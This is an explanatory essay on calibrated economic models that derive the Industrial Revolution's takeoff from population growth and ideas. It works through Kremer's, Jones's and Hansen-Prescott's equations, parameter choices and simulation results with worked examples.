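# Calibrated models of the Industrial Revolution as the outcome of population growth and ideas

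## What a model of the takeoff has to explain

For almost all of history, people in one century lived about as well as people in the next. Around 1800, first in Britain, income per person began to rise, and it has kept rising since. Economists call this shift from stagnation to sustained growth the takeoff. Since the 1990s, several of them have tried to reproduce it in simulated economies. They write equations for how people produce goods, raise children and find new techniques, start the simulation centuries or millennia before 1800, and check whether it produces a long stagnation followed by a takeoff.

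A model of the takeoff has to cover the eras of stagnation and sustained growth with one set of equations, and it has to explain population as well as income. Growth theory came to this problem late. *Inside the black box of population growth* (Le Fur, 2025) describes how development economics and growth theory separated in the mid-twentieth century, with development economics studying stagnation and growth theory studying sustained growth, and how growth theorists at first treated population as a black box.

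### The two records

The record for world population is longer. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assembled a series from one million BC to 1990 out of earlier compilations and United Nations yearbooks. The ancient figures are rough and based on archaeology. In the selection below, the growth rate is the yearly average from each date to the next in Kremer's full series, and the last column shows how long population would take to double at that rate.

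| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 233,000 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 15,400 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 2,060 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 1,240 |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.028% | shrinking |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 279 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 120 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 34 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 38 |
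| 1990 | 5,333 | | |

Bacteria with plenty of food grow exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, but the human population's doubling time kept shrinking. Growth is called hyperbolic when its rate rises with the size of the growing quantity, and if it continued unchecked, the quantity would become infinite at a finite date. Kremer regressed population growth on population over the whole series and found that each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year. But growth stopped between AD 200 and 400 and again in the century of the Mongol invasions, turned negative with the Black Death, and stopped once more between 1600 and 1650.

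Income per person showed no such pattern until very late. In the series in *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998), the English real wage in 1264 equalled its average for 1750–1800. Between 1700 and 1780 the population of the United Kingdom grew by about a third, while output per hour rose only from 82 to 84 cents, in 1985 dollars. By 1989 output per hour had increased 22-fold, to $18.55. *Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations* (Galor, 2026) puts the rise in world income per person over the past two centuries at fourteen-fold.

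A full model also has to match the bottom rows of the table, where population growth peaks in the 1960s and then falls, although people were richer than ever. This fall is part of what demographers call the demographic transition, in which death rates fall, birth rates follow, and higher income stops raising population growth. Hansen and Prescott conclude from regional data going back to 1750 that population growth rises with living standards until these reach about twice their pre-industrial level. At that point population doubles every 35 years. Growth slows as living standards rise further, and in their model it reaches zero once living standards are 18 times the pre-industrial level.

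### Why invention raised population and left income alone

People were inventing things long before 1800, yet income stayed flat. The usual explanation goes back to Thomas Malthus in 1798. It assumes that better-fed parents raise more surviving children and that land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. In a Malthusian economy, higher income raises population until fixed land pushes income back down.

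Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, give a compact version that a reader can work through by hand. Income per adult is

income = (effective land ÷ adults)^(1 − β),

where effective land means acreage multiplied by the quality of farming technique, β is the exponent on labour in production, and 1 − β is the share of land. Take a village with 1,000 adults and 1,000 units of effective land, and set 1 − β to one half. Choose the unit of income so that one unit lets each adult raise exactly one child to adulthood; an adult with 1.2 units then raises 1.2 children on average. Now someone invents a better plough, and the same fields count as 1,440 units.

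| Generation | Adults | Income per adult |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plough | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Plough arrives | 1,000 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1,315 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1,376 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 1,408 | 1.01 |
| In the long run | 1,440 | 1.00 |

The first generation is 20 percent richer. It has more children, who share the same fields and so keep only half the gain, and after four generations hardly any of it remains. The lasting effect is a village 44 percent larger. In Ashraf and Galor's model, long-run income equals the cost of raising a child divided by the fraction of income that parents spend on children, so it does not depend on technology.

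The mechanism also works in reverse. If disease kills part of the population, the survivors have more land each and earn more until numbers recover. Hansen and Prescott find this pattern in England after the Black Death. Between 1410 and 1510, population was about a third below trend and the real wage was more than 50 percent above normal. That rise is larger than the mechanism can explain. Losing a third of its people would raise income in the village above by 22 percent, and even if land took all of output, the gain would be only 50 percent. Something besides scarce labour, or some error in the figures, must account for the rest.

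Ashraf and Galor compare countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Places with better land or more advanced technology had denser populations, but the estimated effects on income were about a tenth as large as those on population density and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In case dense populations had caused the better technology, they predicted each region's technology from how early it took up farming, and predicted that timing from the number of wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication that happened to live there.

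### Why more people meant faster invention

So far the plough has appeared without explanation. The second half of the theory explains where such inventions come from, starting with a difference between ideas and land. A field that feeds one family cannot feed another at the same time, but every farmer who hears of a method of rotating crops can use it, and its discoverer loses nothing. Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use them at once without using them up. Finding the method takes the same effort whether a hundred people or a hundred million will benefit.

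Suppose, as Kremer does in the simplest version of his model, that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many others are alive. Twice the people then produce twice the inventions, and since inventions are nonrival, everyone can use all of them. This closes a loop. More people find more ideas, the ideas raise output from the same land, the extra output supports more people, and they in turn find ideas faster than their grandparents did. In symbols, with P for population and g for inventiveness per person,

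growth rate of technology = g × P

growth rate of population = g × P ÷ (1 − β).

The second line follows from the first because, in a Malthusian economy, population grows until it reaches the limit that technology can support. In the second line, the population growth rate is proportional to population, which is roughly the pattern in Kremer's table until the middle of the twentieth century. This also explains why growth was so slow at first, because in 10,000 BC there were only four million people to have ideas.

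Kremer gives two reasons why his argument can hold even though populous countries have often been poor and not especially inventive. First, ideas cross borders, so the relevant population is everyone in contact with one another. Belgium, for example, is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) without having invented most of what it uses. Second, although crowding may make people poorer and therefore less inventive, income in a Malthusian economy keeps returning to the same level, so over the long run each person's inventiveness stays constant as the population grows.

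An older tradition, associated with the economist Ester Boserup, also links population to invention, but holds that crowding forces people to innovate. Kremer doubts this because invention sped up in the same centuries when incomes were rising and the need to innovate was easing.

The loop can end stagnation. For population to keep up with ever faster invention, it has to grow ever faster, and parents will have the additional children only if income is a little higher than before. But population can grow only so fast. Once technology improves too quickly for population growth to match, income keeps rising, and it rises faster still if richer parents choose smaller families. Kremer shows that a model of this kind must eventually produce a takeoff. Whether the takeoff comes in the eighteenth century or many centuries later depends on the parameter values, which is why economists turned to calibration.

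### Calibrating, simulating and asking "what if"

The method came from research on business cycles. *Quantitative Aggregate Theory* (Kydland 2004), the Nobel lecture of one of the method's founders, describes a model economy as a computer program containing households and businesses whose choices the computer works out period by period. Running the program, which is called simulation, produces time series, such as income or hours worked, that a researcher can compare with real data.

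Before that, the modeller has to choose numbers for the equations, a step called calibration. *The Computational Experiment* (Kydland and Prescott 1994) compares it to marking a thermometer. The maker dips the thermometer in ice water and boiling water, where the right readings are known, and then trusts it in between. The modeller chooses parameter values from outside evidence, or so that the model reproduces a few selected facts. For example, if 36 percent of national income goes to owners of capital, the modeller sets the exponent on capital to 0.36.

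Hansen and Prescott calibrate their takeoff model much like a thermometer, at two fixed points: England before 1800, when population grew 0.3 percent a year and income was flat, and the industrial economies after the Second World War. The equations produce the path of income between them, although Hansen and Prescott also take the response of population to income from the data.

Calibration leaves room for judgement. In *The Galor-Weil Model Revisited*, Lagerlöf (2005) had to set the fixed cost of a child as a share of parents' income. An American estimate put all spending on children at 14.5 percent of national output, or a little over 10 percent without schooling, which the model counts separately. Lagerlöf still chose 15 percent, partly because the simulated population dies out somewhere below 13.5 percent.

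A curve can fit past population data without explaining the growth. In 1960 the engineers von Foerster, Mora and Amiot found that an equation in which population growth rises with population matched the historical figures well. They extended it forward and concluded that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes they were joking. Their equation left out parents' decisions about family size, so it could not account for the possibility that richer people might want fewer children. Kremer's full model allows for this, so it produces similar growth for most of history and then a slowdown.

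Researchers can also use a model with a mechanism to simulate things that never happened. In a counterfactual run, they change one element, keep everything else the same, and measure that element's contribution by comparing the result with the original run. Without the plough, the village stays at 1,000 adults instead of growing to 1,440, so the plough accounts for the other 440. Nobody can rerun the eighteenth century with fewer inventors or a smaller China, so arguments about what caused the takeoff rely heavily on counterfactual runs, which are only as reliable as the model's equations. Kydland and Prescott themselves warned in 1994 that the standard growth theory used for business cycles "fails spectacularly when used to address economic development issues"; four years later, Prescott and Hansen had modified it to produce an industrial revolution.

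### Where the simulations start

The main simulations start much later than Kremer's population series, which opens a million years ago. The economist Charles Jones's 2001 paper, the best-known attempt to derive the takeoff from population and ideas alone, starts its simulation in 25,000 BC with 3.34 million people. The data file for the 1999 working version, *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, records that AD 1 was treated as year 0 and the 1990 population was used for 2000 so that the model could advance in 25-year steps.

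Other models start far later. Lagerlöf's economy stagnates for about 600 years (30 generations of 20 years) before it takes off. Hansen and Prescott simulate eleven periods of 35 years, with six periods, or 210 years, before the takeoff. A late start is fine if the aim is to show how stagnation gives way to growth, but a simulation that begins two centuries before the takeoff assumes the preceding millennia of stagnation and cannot explain why they lasted so long.

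### Three views and four questions

The first view, represented by Jones's model, is that the feedback loop between population and ideas was enough to cause the takeoff, with help from changes in how well societies rewarded inventors. *Malthus to Solow* (2002), the published version of Hansen and Prescott's paper, presents the second view, that the decisive event was when technical progress made it profitable to produce goods by a method that needs no land. The third view, which Galor developed with David Weil and others, is that faster technical change raised the value of schooling until parents chose to have fewer and better-educated children, and population growth stopped offsetting the gains from technical change.

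The models differ on four questions. What sets the date of the takeoff? Was it bound to happen eventually, or could stagnation have gone on indefinitely? Which of the models' claims can we test against the surviving historical record? Do the same equations predict a second takeoff if AI takes over the search for ideas?

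## The view that population and ideas were enough

Jones's model combines the feedback loop between population and ideas with an explanation of how many children parents choose to have. The demographer Ronald Lee had already modelled the loop in 1988, with population and technology pushing each other up at an accelerating pace, and Kremer rebuilt that model in 1993. Lee followed Boserup in attributing invention to crowding, a view Kremer rejected. Kremer's full model, in which population growth eventually slows, has no exact solution, so he analysed it with a diagram. Jones specified equations for each part, gave every parameter a value and simulated the economy forward from 25,000 BC.

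### How people make goods and find ideas

The equation for goods is

Y = A^σ × L^β × T^(1 − β)

where Y is output, A the stock of ideas, L the number of workers and T the amount of land. The exponents on labour and land add up to one for a simple reason. If a second valley has as many workers and as much land as the first and uses the same methods, the two valleys together produce twice as much as one. Nobody has to invent the plough again for the second valley. Any growth in the stock of ideas therefore comes on top, and doubling workers, land and ideas together more than doubles output.

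In practice land is fixed. Jones sets β to 2/3, so doubling the number of workers raises output by 59 percent and cuts output per worker by 21 percent. He sets σ to 1, so the stock of ideas has to grow by 26 percent to make up the loss.

New ideas come from people who look for them:

ΔA = δ × L_A^λ × A^φ

Here ΔA is the number of new ideas in one period of 25 years, L_A is the number of people searching, and the constant δ measures how productive the search is. The exponent λ allows for duplication, since two people working separately may find the same improvement. With λ at 3/4, Jones's value, twice as many searchers find only 68 percent more new ideas. The exponent φ covers the influence of old ideas on new ones. Old ideas can help, as arithmetic helps an astronomer, but new ideas can also become harder to find because people find the easy ones first. With φ at 1/2, old ideas help on balance,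 and when the stock of ideas doubles, the same searchers find 41 percent more new ideas per period. That is a smaller percentage of the larger stock, so technology can keep growing at a constant percentage rate only if the number of searchers grows.

Jones had proposed this equation in 1992, and Kremer adopted it as a generalisation of his own, in which φ equals one. Kremer also examined an alternative in which λ is zero and φ is about four, so that technological growth depends only on the existing level of technology and not on population. The resulting population path fits the historical record about as well, but each doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology did double after the Second World War, and its growth rate did not rise eightfold. Kremer concludes that φ cannot be above one. If so, technological growth could accelerate only because more people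 were searching for new ideas.

The same argument counts against a more recent theory. In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) treat invention as tinkering. People modify an existing good or combine two, three or four of them, and each attempt has a small fixed chance of yielding something better. Possible combinations multiply much faster than goods do, so the variety of goods grows slowly for millennia and then explodes, whatever the size of the population. But once there are many goods, the number of possible combinations of four grows with the fourth power of the number of goods, which amounts to a φ of four. The model fits the hockey-stick shape of world output up to 2015, but, as Koppl and colleagues point out, its output never settles to a steady growth rate.

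To determine how many people become inventors, Jones assumes that inventors receive a fraction π of output, the innovation share, and people who make goods receive the rest. Workers can choose either occupation, so both must pay the same, which happens only when a fraction π of workers are inventors. Landowners receive nothing, and every worker earns the average output per worker. In Jones's simplest run, π is 0.005, or one worker in 200. That is equivalent to about 17,000 full-time inventors worldwide in 25,000 BC and 4.5 million in 1800.

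Koppl and colleagues object that growth models generally assume modern markets and deliberate investment in research, whereas for most of history people made discoveries by chance while tinkering. The objection is stronger against reading π as a payment to inventors in periods such as 25,000 BC, when no such payment existed, than against the equation itself. In the equation, an evening spent trying out a new fish trap can count as search whatever the motive.

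### How parents choose and why deaths fall

Adults in the model divide their time between work, which earns consumption, and raising children. They value consumption only above a subsistence level, c̄, and children only above a minimum number, b̄. The more they have of either, the less they want another unit. Their best choice satisfies

(b − b̄)^η = constant × (c − c̄)^γ ÷ w

where b is births per person, c is consumption and w is the wage. The exponents γ and η, which lie between zero and one, measure how quickly people tire of extra consumption and extra children.

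The numerator measures how well people can afford children, and the denominator measures the pay they lose for each hour spent with them. When wages rise near subsistence, the numerator grows much faster. If subsistence is 50 dollars, someone whose income rises from 51 to 52 dollars is 2 percent richer but has twice as much left after subsistence, and can spend some of the gain on a larger family. For a rich person subsistence hardly matters, so a 1 percent higher wage leaves roughly 1 percent more to spare. Since γ is below one, the numerator then grows by less than 1 percent while the denominator grows by 1 percent. The cost of time with children rises faster than people's willingness to pay it, so births fall.

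The table shows this for γ = 1/2 and η = 1, values chosen for convenience rather than taken from Jones. It leaves out the small loss of consumption from time spent at home.

| Consumption (dollars) | Births above the minimum (peak = 100) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 75 |
| 75 | 94 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 87 |
| 400 | 66 |
| 1,600 | 35 |
| 5,000 | 20 |

Births peak when consumption reaches c̄ ÷ (1 − γ), which is 100 dollars in this example. A γ closer to one moves the peak to a higher income, and at exactly one births would level off and never decline. Family size falls in the model only because parents' time becomes more valuable.

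Deaths per person, d, depend on consumption relative to subsistence. They are very high close to subsistence, drop steeply as people eat better, and then flatten out near a floor. Population changes by the difference between births and deaths:

ΔN = (b − d) × N

where N is the number of people. At subsistence itself, births are at their minimum and deaths at their highest, so the population shrinks. Somewhat above it, births and deaths are equal, and the economy returns to this income in the Malthusian era.

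With land's share at one third, population has to grow three times as fast as the stock of ideas to keep income constant, which it could easily do for most of history. If ideas grow by 0.01 percent a year, population has to grow by only 0.03 percent, and it will when parents are just slightly better off than at the income where births equal deaths. When ideas grow faster, income has to rise a little for population to keep pace, but births peak at a certain income. World population growth never went much above 2 percent a year, and with population growth limited to that rate, income keeps rising once ideas grow by more than about 0.67 percent a year. As income passes the level where births peak in the table, population growth slows.

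In this account, death rates fall before birth rates because rising consumption lowers mortality from the start, through better food, but increases family size for a time before reducing it. In a model with only a Malthusian response, family size would not have declined, and population would have gone on growing at its maximum rate.

### The race between ideas and land

Whether more people eventually make everyone richer or poorer depends on a comparison of parameters. Leaving aside the small fraction of workers who search for ideas, output per worker is A^σ × (T ÷ L)^(1 − β). Land is constant, so

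growth of income = σ × growth of ideas − (1 − β) × growth of population.

Dividing the idea equation by A shows how fast ideas grow:

growth of ideas = δ × L_A^λ ÷ A^(1 − φ).

This rate stays constant only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of population, and the bottom at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of ideas. Setting the two equal gives

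growth of ideas = λ ÷ (1 − φ) × growth of population,

and putting this into the equation for income gives

growth of income = θ × growth of population, where θ = λσ ÷ (1 − φ) − (1 − β).

The two terms in θ measure opposing effects of population on output per worker. A one percent larger population eventually raises it by λσ ÷ (1 − φ) percent because more people find more ideas, and lowers it by 1 − β percent because each person has less land. If θ is positive, the gain from ideas exceeds the loss from having less land per person.

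With Jones's values the first term is 3/4 × 1 ÷ 1/2 = 1.5 and the second is 1/3, so θ is about 1.17. If the population doubles, the ideas it eventually produces multiply output per worker by 2.83, but crowding reduces that by 21 percent, leaving income 2.24 times as high. Jones describes a positive θ as increasing returns to accumulable inputs. People and ideas both accumulate as output grows, and once ideas have adjusted to a doubled population, total output has more than doubled.

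But catching up can take a very long time. When ideas grow by 0.02 percent a year, getting halfway takes about 7,000 years, while the crowding is immediate. The calculation also treats population growth as given, although in the Malthusian era population responded to income and absorbed the gains.

What θ settles in that era is whether population growth speeds up. If population always fills the limit that technology allows, the equations reduce to

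growth of population = constant × L^B, where B = (1 − φ) × θ ÷ σ.

The exponent B measures how strongly population growth responds to population size. If θ is positive, so is B, and each increase in population raises the growth rate. If θ is zero, population grows exponentially. If θ is negative, the harm from crowding outweighs the benefit of the ideas that additional people produce, so growth slows as population rises and the economy never grows fast enough to escape stagnation. Jones's values give a B of 0.58, so a population twice as large grows about 50 percent faster.

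Kremer had stated the same condition, with σ equal to one, and called it weak because land's share of output is small. It is also weak at Jones's parameter values. With the other values fixed, λ could fall to 1/6 before θ reached zero. Duplication would then be so severe that twice as many searchers would find only 12 percent more ideas. Alternatively, φ could fall to −1.25, at which point old ideas would hinder new ones so much that doubling the stock would cut the number of new ideas per period by more than half.

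### Where the numbers come from

Jones's model has 19 parameters. The ones that matter most for the takeoff are these.

| Parameter | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | Exponent on labour | 2/3 | Borrowed: Kremer's land share of one third |
| λ | Effect of more searchers | 3/4 | Round number set in advance |
| φ | Effect of existing ideas | 1/2 | Round number set in advance |
| σ | Exponent on ideas | 1 | Unidentified, set to one |
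| c̄ | Subsistence consumption | 50 dollars | Round number set in advance |
| δ | Productivity of search | 0.554 | Fitted |
| π | Innovation share | 0.005 | Held constant in the run without shocks |

Most of the remaining parameters shape the birth and death curves, and Jones fits them so that the rates follow the demographic transition. The existence of a transition in the model is therefore less interesting than its timing, which depends on when income rises, and income depends on the rest of the model.

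Kremer based his land share of one third on informal reasoning. Sharecroppers usually give landlords less than half the harvest, and even very poor people put some effort into processing food, making clothes and building shelter, where land matters less. He called the estimate generous. A high land share works against the theory because crowding then reduces output per person by more.

No historical evidence can reveal σ, because nobody knows how to count ideas. Suppose one historian measures the stock of ideas so that output is proportional to it, with σ = 1 and φ = 1/2. Another who uses the square of that number will find that σ is 1/2 and φ is 3/4, but both will predict the same population and income in every century, with the same θ of 1.17. Setting σ to 1 therefore only fixes the unit of measurement. Because the choice of measure also changes φ, φ has no meaning on its own, and a statement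 such as "old ideas help to find new ones" depends partly on how one counts ideas.

The search parameter δ has a similar problem. It always appears multiplied by π^λ, so an economy with many unproductive searchers can grow at the same rate as one with a few very productive ones. Nobody can observe either number for the Stone Age, so the population record can at best determine their product.

The subsistence level c̄, set at 50 dollars, is the income at which people have nothing left over and the population would be dying out. Typical income in the Malthusian era has to be higher, which is why 50 dollars may look far too low beside the figures from Koppl and colleagues, who report that world output per person before the Industrial Revolution moved between about 450 and 700 dollars at 1990 prices.

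Jones uses Kremer's population series as the target, and the data file lists 36 figures from 25,000 BC onward. Only nine are for dates before AD 1, although that period makes up more than nine tenths of the simulated time. The simulation takes 1,080 steps of 25 years each, and there are only two observations to match in the first 600 steps, which run up to 10,000 BC.

Kremer had tried to estimate λ and φ from data. He combined the finding that population growth was roughly proportional to population before the demographic transition, which requires B to be about one, with modern growth rates of 2 percent a year for technology and 1 percent for population. The only values that fit both are λ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5. A λ above one means that searchers help each other more than they duplicate each other's work, as they might in a city where specialists can meet. Jones's λ of 3/4 implies the opposite.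 Both sets of values make θ positive, at 1.67 for Kremer and 1.17 for Jones, but imply quite different speeds of acceleration.

Koppl and colleagues know of only one growth model, apparently Jones's, that generates a hockey stick in population, output and income together, and they complain that it does so "only at the cost of relatively high parameterization". Their own model has nine parameters to Jones's 19, but the comparison somewhat favors their model because they feed in the historical population figures as data and do not explain the demographic transition. Many of Jones's parameters define birth and death curves, which produce things that Koppl and colleagues take as given. The complaint is fairer for the takeoff alone, because its date depends heavily on one freely chosen number, δ.

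### The run without shocks

Jones first simulates the economy without shocks such as plagues or good harvests, holding the innovation share at 0.005 and δ at 0.554. Income per person barely moves for thousands of years, then takes off close to the historical date, and birth rates eventually fall.

The simulated population, however, is too high throughout and ends above 400 billion, compared with the 5.3 billion Jones uses for the year 2000.

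The low value of B explains much of this. Suppose that population starts at 3.34 million in 25,000 BC, follows the growth equation containing B, and would become infinite in 2000 if births had no ceiling. These conditions determine the equation's constant, and therefore the population path, for both Jones's exponent of 0.58 and Kremer's simple case of 1.

| | B = 0.58 | B = 1 | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
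| Growth per year at the start | 0.0063% | 0.0037% | 0.0031% |
| Population in AD 1 | 290 million | 45 million | 170 million |
| Population in 1500 | 3.1 billion | 180 million | 425 million |
| Population when growth reaches 2% a year | 64 billion | 1.8 billion | 3.0 billion |

This simplification omits the ceiling on births in Jones's model but reproduces the problem. When growth responds weakly to size, an economy that must explode after 27,000 years has to start growing faster, and it needs far more people before it reaches modern growth rates. Kremer's exponent errs in the other direction until the modern era and comes closer at the end. Kremer's own estimates of B from the population series range from 0.91 to 1.43, well above Jones's 0.58, though he warns that they are very imprecise.

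Raising δ so that searchers found more ideas would bring about the takeoff with fewer people, but thousands of years too early. With everything else constant, a longer stagnation ends with more people alive, and in Jones's economy no single δ gets both the length and the population right. He fits both by adding shocks and letting the innovation share rise over time. On its own, the feedback between population and ideas produced a takeoff in the simulation, but with about 75 times as many people as the real world had.

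### One set of equations for 27,000 years

Even with that error, the run strongly supports the view. People in the simulation have the same tastes in 25,000 BC as in 2000, search for ideas in the same way, and work the same land. Nothing new is introduced in 1800. The same equations produce stagnation, takeoff and the demographic transition, because the economy behaves differently with four million people than with a billion. Someone who believes that the Industrial Revolution needed a special cause, such as a new attitude to commerce or a change in government, has to explain why the simulated economy takes off without one.

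This view rests on a few assumptions that are hard to deny. Jones later restated the theory with just two, that people produce ideas and that those ideas can raise everyone's income because they are nonrival. Kremer acknowledged that a series of particular events that sped technology up or slowed it down might explain the population record, but he saw little reason to prefer such an explanation when a simple theory already fits.

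Kremer allowed for a change around 1800. A statistical test on his full population series does not reject the hypothesis that the same relationship held before and after that date, but it is possible to find a break when the series ends in 1960. He thought it plausible that inventors had become more productive, either because society changed or because a cluster of related inventions became possible at the same time. World population figures alone cannot be used to distinguish between these two explanations.

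Jones leaves out regions, physical capital and education. He presents these omissions as simplifications that let him see how much population and ideas can explain by themselves. This defence is stronger for some omissions than for others.

Jones's omission of capital is the easiest to defend, because it makes the takeoff harder for his model to explain. Machines and buildings accumulate as output grows, so including them strengthens the loop. Kremer notes that adding capital hardly changes his analysis, and considers an economy in which labour has a share of 0.6, capital 0.3 and land 0.1. With those shares, if capital grows in step with output and Jones's other values stay the same, θ rises from 1.17 to 2.

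Treating the world as one economy is reasonable for ideas that have thousands of years to spread. Fire, iron tools and tame dogs crossed continents long before anyone could have recorded it. The Americas were cut off before 1492, but in Kremer's figures they held only about 3 percent of the world's people. Other estimates are higher, but most of humanity was still within reach of the same inventions. Because Jones's model has a single world economy, it cannot explain why Britain took off before India, or why the countries with the most people in 1800 were not the ones that industrialised.

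A more serious gap is that the model leaves out education. Parents decide how many children to have but not how much to teach them, and a person in 1990 is no better at finding ideas, given the same stock to build on, than a person in 25,000 BC. The spread of schooling could enter only as a rise in δ or π from outside the model. If parents had smaller families mainly to educate their children, Jones's equations would give the right birth rates for the wrong reason.

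Jones's model also has only one way to make goods. Land has the same exponent in the production function in 1990 as in 25,000 BC, even though a modern factory or office uses very little land. People in the model overcome the limits of land by having ideas fast enough, and they never find a way of producing that needs hardly any land.

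## The view that a new way of producing goods was decisive

In Hansen and Prescott's model, firms have a second way of producing goods, which needs no land, and the takeoff begins when they first find it profitable. Technology improves at rates the modeller chooses, regardless of population size, and the model computes how firms and families respond.

### One good, two processes

The economy makes a single good, which people can consume or turn into capital such as tools and buildings. Firms can make it in two ways. The first, which Hansen and Prescott call the Malthus process and compare to a family farm, uses capital, labour and land:

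Y_M = M × K^κ × L^μ × T^(1 − κ − μ)

The second resembles a factory and uses only capital and labour. They call it the Solow process, after Robert Solow, whose growth model fits modern industrial economies:

Y_S = S × K^α × L^(1 − α)

K is capital, and L and T are labour and land, as in Jones's model. M and S are the total factor productivity of the land-using and landless processes, respectively. The exponents κ and α are the weights of capital in those two processes, and μ is the weight of labour in the land-using process. Hansen and Prescott, who write φ for κ and θ for α, chose the first set of values below. The second set comes from a later application of the model to England.

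| | Capital | Labour | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-using process, original values | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Landless process, original values | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Land-using process, values for England | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Landless process, values for England | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 |

If capital and the number of workers both double, the landless process produces twice as much. With the original values, the land-using process produces only 62 percent more, because the amount of land stays the same.

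Both processes are available from the first period, so the model does not include the invention of the factory. Firms could build one at any time, but for centuries it would lose money. In each 35-year period, M grows by 3.2 percent and S by 51.8 percent, or about 0.09 and 1.2 percent a year. The growth rate of M is calibrated to England before 1800 and that of S to the post-war industrial economies.

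In the model, people live for two periods. When young, they work, consume half their wage and invest the other half in capital and land. When old, they rent both to firms, sell the land to the next generation and consume the proceeds. Population growth depends on how much the young consume.

### Why income stagnates under the first process

As long as S is too low, everyone works with the land-using process. As in the village with the new plough, a rise in M then brings higher wages only until the population has caught up. Capital grows along with the population in the long run, so only land holds output back, and income per person stays constant when

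growth of population = growth of M ÷ (1 − κ − μ).

With land's share at 0.3, productivity growth of 0.09 percent a year goes entirely into population growth of 0.3 percent a year. Wages and the return on capital do not change, but land becomes more expensive because more people compete for it. English land rents likewise fell and rose with the population between 1450 and 1800.

The flat income before the takeoff is a weak test of the model, because Hansen and Prescott chose the population function so that, at the initial standard of living, population grows at exactly the rate that keeps income constant.

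### When the second process pays

A landless firm takes the wage w and the rent on capital r from the land-using economy around it, since it has to hire workers away from farms. Suppose it has a budget of one unit of output. Given the exponents, its cheapest plan is to spend a fraction α on capital and the rest on labour, which gets it α ÷ r units of capital and (1 − α) ÷ w workers. These produce

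S × (α ÷ r)^α × ((1 − α) ÷ w)^(1 − α).

If the result is less than one, the firm has spent more than it made. It breaks even or better when

S ≥ (r ÷ α)^α × (w ÷ (1 − α))^(1 − α).

The right-hand side is the threshold. With the values for England, normal income per person is 55 in index units and the wage is 35.75. The return on capital is 1.97, so someone who lends one unit gets 1.97 back after 25 years, a return of about 2.8 percent a year. These values give a threshold of 24.8.

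Wages and the return on capital are constant in the Malthusian economy, so the threshold is constant too. Better farming does not raise it for long, because population growth absorbs the gains. Any steady growth of S therefore eventually brings the landless process into use, which is why Hansen and Prescott call the transition inevitable.

Once firms use both processes, competition turns the condition into an equality, and wages depend on S. If the return on capital stays the same, a 51.8 percent rise in S doubles the wage, because each worker also has more capital. Population growth can no longer push wages down as it did before, because additional workers can take factory jobs instead of crowding onto the land.

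Farming never disappears in the model, because land has no other use and the workers who stay each have more of it and produce more. But after only three generations of the simulation, less than 1 percent of capital and labour remain in the land-using process. The value of land falls relative to output, as it did in the United States, where farmland was worth 88 percent of a year's output in 1870 and 9 percent in 1990. Population growth speeds up at first and slows later because the population function is specified that way, and Hansen and Prescott acknowledge that their theory does not explain why richer people eventually have smaller families.

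### How long the wait lasts

The waiting time depends on how far S starts below the threshold and how fast it grows. The table assumes S starts at a tenth of the threshold.

| Growth of S per 25 years | Years until adoption |
|---|---|
| 0.74%, the rate for farming in the application to England | 7,800 |
| 10% | 600 |
| 27% | 240 |
| 35%, equivalent to the original 51.8% per 35 years | 190 |

If S starts at a hundredth of the threshold, each wait is twice as long. The growth rate of M does not appear in the calculation. Even if farming improved faster than factories, firms would eventually adopt the landless process, because improvements in farming would not change wages.

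In Jones's model, a plague that permanently halved the population would delay the takeoff, because fewer people find fewer ideas. In Hansen and Prescott's model, it would temporarily raise wages and therefore the threshold, but S would keep growing at the same rate.

S cannot have grown at the original rate for very long. At 51.8 percent per generation, S a thousand years before adoption would have been about 1/150,000 of the threshold, and it is hard to imagine a factory that unproductive. S must have begun to grow faster at some point, and the model does not explain why.

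### England from 1245 to 1845

The economic historian Gregory Clark has reconstructed English productivity, population, income and capital from the thirteenth century onward. Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, averaged these figures over 25-year periods and used them to run the model from 1245 to 1845.

Hansen and colleagues use Clark's productivity series as M, the productivity of the land-using process. They continue to do so after 1745, although the series covers the whole economy, including any factories. Before and after the years with data, M grows by 0.74 percent per period, matching average population growth between 1245 and 1745. They tried several values for normal income and chose 55, which best fitted the income series.

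Nobody has data on S before firms began to use the landless process. Hansen and colleagues set it to 25 in 1745, the smallest whole number above the threshold in that year. It then grows by 10 percent per period until 1870 and by 27 percent per period from 1895, which eventually gives income growth of 1.5 percent a year. They don't specify its earlier values, since any value below the threshold gives the same results. The date of 1745 is therefore an assumption of the model.

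To reproduce plague deaths, they multiply the population by 0.8 in each of the seven periods from 1295 to 1445, on top of its normal growth. Without births to offset them, these shocks would leave 21 percent of the original population. The first comes before the Black Death of 1348, so the shocks represent whatever reduced the population in those years, not just plague.

In the main run, the simulated population falls until the mid-fifteenth century, as the real one did. Afterwards it grows more slowly than the real population, especially from 1750. Simulated income per person follows the recorded fluctuations quite well. In 1745, 12 percent of workers and 31 percent of capital move to the landless process, which uses three and a half times as much capital per worker. Its share of capital passes 95 percent in 1870, and its share of labour does so in 1895.

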